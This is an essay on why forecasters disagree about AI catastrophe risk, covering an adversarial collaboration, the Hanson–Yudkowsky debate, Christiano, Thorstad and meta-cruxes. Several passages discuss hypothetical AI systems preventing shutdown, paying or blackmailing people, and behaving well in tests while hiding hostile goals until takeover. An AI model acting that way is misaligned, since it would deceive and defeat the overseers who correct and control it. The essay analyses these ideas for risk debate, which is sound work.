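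For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change theirs. For the sceptics, it was whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

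Deferring to other people is one practice that people call an outside view, and here it did not bring the two sides closer to agreement. For the median pair, learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers was expected to increase disagreement by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than just following their friends. Treating it that way is reasonable, but it requires deciding whose change of mind counts as evidence.

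### What they expected in the long run

The two sides disagreed less about the distant future than their main forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over how long such a system would take to gain power over events. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

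The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction from AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

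(The figures are medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.) Both sides thought AI had a substantial chance of doing enormous harm over a thousand years, and some sceptics regarded even a 1% risk of extinction as very high. But part of this agreement comes from grouping very different outcomes together. The two sides' median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, which differ by a factor of 600.

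The sceptics had both outside-view and inside-view reasons for expecting a long delay. They argued that powerful AI, like projects generally, would take longer than its developers expected, which is the reasoning behind the planning-fallacy experiments. They also compared AI with self-driving cars, which could already handle most situations but have been held back by the last few difficult ones. Other reasons concerned mechanisms, such as the possibility that AI would run short of useful training data or master mental work long before robots could do physical work. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost, a deliberate decision or something else.

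Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots to act in the world, because it could use computer networks or pay or blackmail people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up further research, which might leave little time between useful AI and overwhelmingly capable AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over a similar claim in 2008.

The participants also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off ("instrumental convergence"). Sceptics accepted that this was possible but thought nobody had shown it was likely. They pointed out that deception and violence have drawbacks, and that a system trained on human writing might absorb human values. A forecaster would still have to judge these object-level claims after choosing a reference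 class.

The two sides differed even more clearly on economic growth, though this difference doesn't explain their views on risk. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%, while the sceptics' ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%.

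Yet the participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would make catastrophe more likely. Across both sides, ten thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable, while others thought an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control the AI running it. A reader who accepts Hanson's or Roodman's forecast of explosive growth therefore still has to decide whether that growth would raise or lower the risk.

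### General views of the world

Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreements about AI often came from broader differences. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity very unlikely. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. After humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents. By this comparison, people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than they were.

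Both groups start from the past, the sceptics from the record of human societies and the concerned group from the record of species. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which is an ordinary use of a base rate. This part of the disagreement looks like a careful, moderated form of reference class tennis.

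The two groups also differed in method. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, and wanted to see an AI system behave dangerously before they became seriously worried.

A reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether "worldview" was the right word for this. The concerned participants might trust long arguments on every subject, which would be a general view about method, or only on AI, in which case they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The collaboration has not yet settled which is true, and the institute lists the question among those for further research.

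### The burden of proof

Another reader suggested that the difference in method might result from the positions people were defending. Nobody has ever built AGI, a technology that could kill everyone, or a supply chain that could run without people. A sceptic can simply point to this record, while somebody who expects a break with it has to explain why, usually in several steps. If this is right, the concerned participants may have no special liking for theory and would argue like the sceptics on a subject where the historical record supported their view.

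The commenter who replied accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them, and that these had failed to persuade intelligent people with strong forecasting records. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have an obvious motive to believe the arguments, since they would be some of the most important people in history if the arguments were right.

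The first part of this reply takes an outside view of arguments, like Hanson's 2005 proposal to count predictions of unprecedented events. Both are weak because nobody has done the counting. The appeal to the sceptics' records was reasonable when the commenter made it, but the later scoring weakens it. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts about AI progress, and their accuracy on short-term questions had no clear connection with their views on catastrophe.

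The burden of proof also depends on which outcome a person treats as the default. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants argued that survival would require many things to go right. According to the same forum discussion, the sceptics' summaries of their opponents left out this second argument. For illustration, if extinction requires six steps and each has an even chance, the risk is below 2%. If survival requires six safeguards to hold and each is 90% reliable, the risk is 47%. Neither calculation is more rigorous than the other. A forecaster has to decide first whether disaster or safety is the outcome that needs explaining, and this requires some view of how advanced AI would behave.

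### The people and the method

The collaboration had only 22 participants, so it cannot separate the effect of a forecasting method from the other differences between the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap reflects the selection and does not measure how far apart people are in general. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were domain experts. The groups differed in training and in whom they trusted. The institute also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on questions and met deadlines more often, and wondered whether personality played a part.

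No one assigned the forecasters a method, so their existing views may have influenced which one they used. People who already expect the world to change slowly may be drawn to base rates because base rates support that expectation, and people alarmed by AI may come to value the arguments that alarmed them. In either case, the difference in method would not be the cause of the disagreement. In the planning-fallacy experiments, the researchers decided which students would relate the past to the present task, so they could show that doing so changed the students' forecasts.

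A similar experiment on AI would randomly assign forecasters with mixed opinions to start from either reference classes or a model of causes. If the two groups then reached very different average estimates of risk, the difference in method would have caused at least that gap. Researchers could run this experiment without waiting to see whose forecasts come true.

Accuracy will take longer to assess. More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the collaboration's questions also run to 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 if it turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

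## Is method the crux, or claims about AI?

Nobody has randomly assigned forecasters a method to see how much it changes their estimates of AI risk. The next best evidence comes from comparing who agrees with whom. If method explains the disagreement best, people who use the same method should agree more about the risk than people who share a particular belief about AI. Someone who changes method without learning anything new about AI should also reach a noticeably different conclusion.

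The second condition is the test for a crux, and *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, a LessWrong post, invites readers to apply it to their own estimates of existential risk. Two candidates are the claim that one project could outgrow the rest of the world and the claim that past cases are a better guide to AI than reasoning about mechanisms. The claim about method is a crux only if accepting it would change the estimate on its own. Someone who has been persuaded to use reference classes, but still has to choose between past growth modes and the extinction of other species, has no particular forecast yet.

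### Neither man keeps to one method

Hanson and Yudkowsky each use both methods, even though their disagreement should be the clearest case of a clash between them. Hanson's outside view of economic growth predicts a drastic speed-up. He restated this prediction in *AI risk, again* (2023), expecting the economy to double every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries. But his book *The Age of Em* is about an economy of "ems", which are software copies of individual human brains. Nobody has made an em, so he had no past cases to count and reasoned from economic theory about how ems would live and work.

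Yudkowsky recommends base rates for ordinary projects, and he supports his forecast for AI with two past events, the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence. In the 2008 debate he asked Hanson what set Engelbart's team apart from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred".

Hanson and Yudkowsky have also both recommended cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Their collection includes a post by Hanson on the subject, "We Agree: Get Froze". Nobody has ever revived a person frozen this way, so both men had to reason about what freezing preserves and what future technology could repair. A reader of Hanson's 2023 statement cited cryonics as a case where he argues from first principles, and wondered why he would not do the same for AI.

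Another reader of the statement thought that Hanson relied mostly on an outside view and Yudkowsky on a more concrete inside view. Hanson rejected this description. He argued that nobody can have a concrete inside view of systems nobody has seen, so Yudkowsky must be relying on abstractions too.

Hanson and Yudkowsky even briefly shared a causal model in 2008. Hanson had listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead when several firms race to make the next version of a product. The gap grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if rivals can see and copy one another's work, or if the leader has to buy supplies from them. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested others, many of which Hanson added. They still disagreed about AI because they had different views of what values these factors would take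 in its case.

### Four claims about AI

Four claims about AI separate the two men, and each is a rival to method as an explanation of their disagreement.

| Claim | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Progress can come in sudden large jumps | Rarely; most progress is many small improvements | Yes, because improvements can build on one another |
| One project could outgrow the rest of the world | Very unlikely | Likely enough to dominate planning |
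| A powerful AI would turn on its makers | Testing, law and competition would usually prevent it | Yes, unless somebody first learns how to give it good values |
| Replacement by AI descendants would be a loss | Not clearly worse than other ways the future could change | Yes, unless the AI's values are good |

### Lumpiness

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson explained why it matters so much to him, using an example in which human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If human-level AI depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance that it arrives next year is about one in 200, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on many small steps, the wait will be within perhaps 10% of the average,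 and the chance that it arrives next year is almost zero.

The risk of an early surprise falls quickly as the number of remaining steps grows. If n steps come one after another, each takes the same time on average, and each could be finished at any moment, then the standard deviation of the arrival date is 200/√n years.

| Steps remaining | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival within ten years |
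|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 4.9% |
| 2 | 141 years | 0.5% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.006% |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically zero |

But the low chances also depend on the average wait of 200 years, so someone can accept everything Hanson says about lumpiness and still expect AI soon. If a hundred steps remain and they take only ten years altogether, smooth progress makes AI nearly certain to arrive in about ten years. Hanson estimated in the interview that human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers reported slow progress on the problems they knew best. He gave that estimate before the language models that led many researchers to expect a much shorter wait.

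His evidence for small steps is an outside view of innovation. In every academic field, he said, the most cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was a lump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of progress in computing. The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, because citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, not how much it improved a machine.

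Hanson also has a theory of why AI should be no different. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, so improving any one helps only a little. He suspects people who expect a simple key to intelligence have in mind somebody like the mathematician John von Neumann, and imagine that five things set him apart from the rest of us, rather than 100,000.

Yudkowsky's most important counterexample is the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's but has had vastly greater effects. Hanson replied that culture made the difference. In his account, humans became modestly better at watching, copying, controlling their hands and making sounds, which carried them past a threshold where they could build on one another's discoveries.

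This account fits progress by small steps, but it also shows that a small step across a threshold can change the world, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears. It is more reassuring about speed, because culture built up very slowly and across many people. Yudkowsky's argument does not require a single enormous discovery, though. If each gain makes the next one easier, small improvements could add up to a sudden rise.

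Hanson told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence might change if he saw large, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to how well a system worked. Above all, he would want evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. By the test for a crux, he was naming a claim about how minds work, and he could accept such evidence without giving up the outside view.

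### One project against the world

In his 2023 statement, Hanson accepted that a single innovation may have started each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions. But large parts of the world then grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He argued that an AI project would have to keep its key innovation from every rival during the explosion to do so. The system would also have to be far smarter in nearly all important areas and able to coordinate its enormous internal workings.

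He made a similar argument a month later in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. He put the chance of the whole scenario at much less than 1%.

How small the chance is depends on whether these features occur together. Suppose each is found in one innovation in ten. If they are independent, one innovation in a thousand has all three. But a method that lets an AI improve itself might well be both lumpy and broadly useful. If those two features always occur together, one innovation in a hundred has all three. Hanson's rarity argument takes an outside view, but the probability it gives depends on a claim about self-improvement.

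*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replied that a superintelligent system could create its own highly productive economy from scratch, and that it would be far more than capable of handling the difficulty of coordinating itself. A commenter, evidently Hanson, objected that the system becomes superintelligent only after it has overtaken all the others, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good objection, because the early growth is the part that needs explaining.

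Both sides have named the claim that software can rapidly race past human control as a crux. Yudkowsky's original case for working on the problem early was that an intelligence explosion would leave no time to act once it began. Hanson told AI Impacts that this was "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario", but he rejected it because he thought the scenario unlikely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* calls the claim "a huge crux for me". If either side changed its mind about the claim, its conclusion would change even if its method stayed the same.

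### Whether AI would turn on its makers

Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, each with similarly able competitors. In the Quillette essay he argued that makers and customers would roughly choose the values implicit in what the systems do. They would see those values in everyday behaviour and test them in unusual situations. They would have good reason to keep checking, since they would bear the consequences of most mistakes. He compared the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners.

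He expects the restraints that work on people to work on AI too, and does not rely on AI being kind. Most working adults could in principle kill the retired and take their property, but he thinks they refrain mainly because of the law and other people's disapproval, not altruism. Anyone who starts such a robbery also risks becoming the victim of the next one.

Yudkowsky expects the opposite. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die. The threat of punishment restrains only those who might lose, so Hanson's argument is much weaker if one system can defeat all the others. His argument also assumes that AI systems would want humans in their coalition. European colonial powers often fought each other and still conquered other peoples, and rival AI systems might treat humans the same way.

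The comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* discussed whether AI companies would notice a problem in time. One commenter argued that the companies had no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic stop for a training run that produced them. Hanson apparently replied that firms track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers started to leave. The commenter did not expect a hostile superintelligence to drive customers away before its takeover had succeeded. If so, companies that watched their revenue would notice an AI that served customers badly but would miss a hostile one that served them well until it could take over.

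Under a LessWrong link to *What are reasonable AI fears?*, another commenter defended Hanson's view that people roughly choose an AI's values. The commenter cited GPT-4, which behaved far better than the raw model reportedly did before it was trained on human feedback. The commenter admitted that this could be deception but thought it somewhat unlikely. Whether good behaviour in testing shows good values is again a question about AI. Researchers can investigate it directly by training models to have hidden goals and checking whether the tests find them.

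### Whether replacement would be a loss

The last claim is about what people should want, so no forecasting method can settle it. Hanson pointed out that human values have already changed enormously and every generation has had to leave the future to successors it could not control. He said that unless something limits this change, people should model it as a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction and the total distance has no limit. He was not convinced that the values of AI descendants would change much more than those of human descendants.

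In a more recent essay, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson wrote that most of the problems people have with AI are really problems with the future, which AI might bring sooner. A reader replied that society may not be able to adapt in time. Hanson answered that speed was indeed the main difference AI would make.

Speed matters a good deal even in Hanson's own model. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a thousand years, or about 40 generations, would carry values about six times as far as one generation does. Hanson wrote in the Quillette essay that an AI economy might put people through thousands of years' worth of change in a single lifetime. People alive then would have to live with changes that would otherwise have reached only their distant descendants. And if AI killed them, their deaths would be a loss to them whatever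 values their successors had.

Yudkowsky does not object to a powerful successor as such. In 2008 he wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could still be "quite Friendly", depending on its ultimate values. He fears that if its makers have not solved the problem of giving it good values, an AI would produce a future that nobody, human or otherwise, would have reason to value. Hanson regards ems as far more human than other kinds of AI, so a future full of ems would trouble him less than it would someone who sees them as mere software. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

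### People who break the pattern

Of four well-known writers, two extrapolate from the past and two reason about mechanisms, and each pair has one writer who is calm about AI and one who is alarmed. If method determined how worried people are, both extrapolators would be calm and the other two would be alarmed.

| Main way of reasoning | Very worried | Much less worried |
|---|---|---|
| Past trends | Christiano | Hanson |
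| Mechanisms | Yudkowsky | Thorstad |

Paul Christiano extrapolated long-run growth much as Hanson did, and expects AI progress to be fairly continuous. He nevertheless put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. He thinks people could lose control gradually, as they hand more decisions to systems they cannot properly check.

Hanson read one of Christiano's accounts of such a failure as a claim about the "agency problem", the risk that someone who acts on another's behalf serves their own interests instead. He objected that economists' research does not show the problem getting worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano answered that he had not been making that claim, which left Hanson "baffled". The research concerns human agents, who differ from one another in intelligence much less than a superintelligent AI would differ from its owners. Hanson and Christiano have similar habits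 of forecasting, but they still disagreed about the danger.

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length in writing how suddenly AI would take off. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Yudkowsky expected much less warning and pointed again to the step from apes to humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work on useful abilities all along.

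Much like Yudkowsky's earlier dispute with Hanson, this one was between someone who trusted continuous trends and someone who expected a break in them. This time, however, both thought AI could well destroy human control of the future. They disagreed about how much warning there would be, and therefore about which safety work would be useful.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also struggled to find a near-term question on which their views clearly differed. They eventually gave forecasts for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems met that deadline, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one. A single toss landing heads is equally strong evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

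The philosopher David Thorstad reasons largely from mechanisms and is not worried about an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve itself fast enough to leave people far behind. His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved over forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on research.

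Yudkowsky's 2008 argument did not include a figure like this one, which is compatible with his conclusion. If chips doubled in power every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, so an 18-fold rise in difficulty means each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's example, where the researchers are software running on their own chips, progress speeds up unless each doubling takes at least 100% more research than the one before.

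The example is too simple to refute Thorstad, but it shows where the two disagree. Both reason from causes and accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether AI researchers would improve faster than the problems get harder, which is a question about AI.

None of the four relies on only one method. Thorstad also starts by giving the hypothesis a low probability because its growth claims are extraordinary, and he warns that other fast growth has usually levelled off. Christiano's point about apes concerns mechanisms. Because the four were hand-picked, the table shows only that a person can use either method and be worried or calm, not how common each combination is. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants did give more weight to theoretical arguments than the sceptics did.

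### How method decides what counts as evidence

Method could still matter more than any single claim, if it determines which arguments a person will listen to. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, a LessWrong post from 2024, develops this idea. It uses "meta-crux" for a disagreement about how to form beliefs or make decisions, and proposes four for AI risk:

- whether a chain of reasoning is enough to justify serious concern, or whether people should wait for empirical evidence or a proof;
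- whether to give more weight to object-level arguments or to broad economic models and reference classes;
- how far to defer to experts and to other well-informed people;
- how much risk to tolerate.

The post's author had studied these debates as part of a doctorate but offered the list as personal impressions, not the result of a rigorous method. The second item is the dispute between the outside and inside views. The author could not find precise definitions for the two groups and referred readers to Kokotajlo's essay.

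The third includes a prediction that forecasts would converge if everyone deferred more and spread out if everyone stopped deferring. The author observed that people who trust their own judgment include both those who take the risk extremely seriously and those who dismiss it, so a change in how much people defer would affect how far apart their forecasts are without favouring either side.

The dispute over *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* shows how people's method can determine what they count as evidence. Hanson pointed out that fears of automation have flared up about every three decades since at least the 1930s, each time after impressive demonstrations, and that predictions of an imminent explosion were always wrong. The essay does not count this as evidence at all, because it holds that the danger begins near human-level intelligence and that earlier machines were as harmless as a pile of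 uranium just below the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. Hanson told AI Impacts that he wanted to ask worried people whether they would still expect AGI soon if they considered only how things look from the outside, but answering on those terms means ignoring most of Yudkowsky's argument.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) names a similar split in its title. Its author recalls seeing the first sign of a tsunami in ChatGPT after its launch in 2022, while most people looking at the same product were dismissive.

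Some made-up numbers show why evidence about AI might then move people so little. Suppose a theoretical argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe. Two people agree that the chance is 1% if such arguments are worthless, but one thinks there is a 5% chance that such arguments are reliable and the other thinks 60%. New research then strengthens the argument, so that it implies an 80% chance of catastrophe.

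| | Before the research | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the argument at 5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Trusts the argument at 60% | 30.4% | 48.4% |

The research raises the sceptic's forecast by only 1.5 points, while raising the sceptic's trust from 5% to 60% would have made the forecast almost nine times as high. If real people are like this, they could argue about lumpiness for years and hardly change their forecasts, because they disagree about how much such arguments should count. This would help to explain why the two sides in the adversarial collaboration could repeat each other's arguments but still not converge.

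But good evidence about AI should change the level of trust. A theory that correctly predicts how new systems behave deserves more trust than one that has predicted nothing. One reader of Hanson's 2023 statement thought the whole disagreement was about how special AI is compared with other technologies, and that either side would have to change its plans drastically if the other convinced it. That is a good case for a single deep crux, but "AI is unlike other technologies" is itself a claim about AI. A second reader replied that trend extrapolation doesn't predict safety or disaster until somebody chooses the trends, and that anyone who thinks hard about which trends are fundamental already has a model.

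### When the conclusion comes first

People may also choose a method because it suits what they already believe. At the start of 2026, a writer for the magazine The Argument reviewed the previous year's predictions about AI and complained that many followed from the forecaster's feelings. Some people who hated AI concluded that it would have little economic effect. Some who liked technology compared it to the internet, and so expected it to make everyone richer without much disruption. Such a comparison looks like an outside view but adds nothing to the forecast, because someone with different feelings would have picked a different one.

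Changing methods between subjects doesn't by itself show that Hanson and Yudkowsky choose methods to suit their conclusions. Economic growth has a long record and cryonics has no successes, so it makes sense to treat them differently. A better test is whether someone keeps a method when they dislike the result. Hanson partly passes, since he kept his growth forecast although he found the historical pattern hard to believe on its own. Training could also explain both a person's method and their beliefs. Economists learn to use growth statistics and also learn that competition usually spreads the gains, so Hanson would have both the method and the belief even if neither caused the other.

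Yudkowsky's history is a clearer test, because his conclusion changed while his method, reasoning about how minds work, stayed much the same. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled that as a young man he had wanted to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it. Giving up that one belief turned him from trying to hasten AI to warning about it.

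One case does not show that every disagreement has such a simple cause. *The Crux List*, a long catalogue of disputed points about AI risk, was partly meant to show that no single point would settle a large share of the debates, as its author explained in a comment. Comments on the "meta-cruxes" post added two more possible cruxes. One was whether technology that raises total output always leaves everyone better off in the long run, which the post's author considered closer to an object-level forecast. The other was whether people should accept human extinction if something more advanced takes their place. The post's author agreed that this question matters to some people, but doubted that many find such a replacement acceptable.

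A more recent convert also describes the change mainly in terms of AI. *The Education of a Doomer* (September 2026) explains its author's move from excitement about AI to extreme concern, under headings such as economics, alignment and control. The economics section begins with an outside view the author once held: people have automated 99% of the jobs of 1790 without causing mass unemployment. Giving up that comparison could count as a change of method, but if the author gave it up because AI seemed able to do work that earlier machines could not, the change of method followed from a claim about AI.
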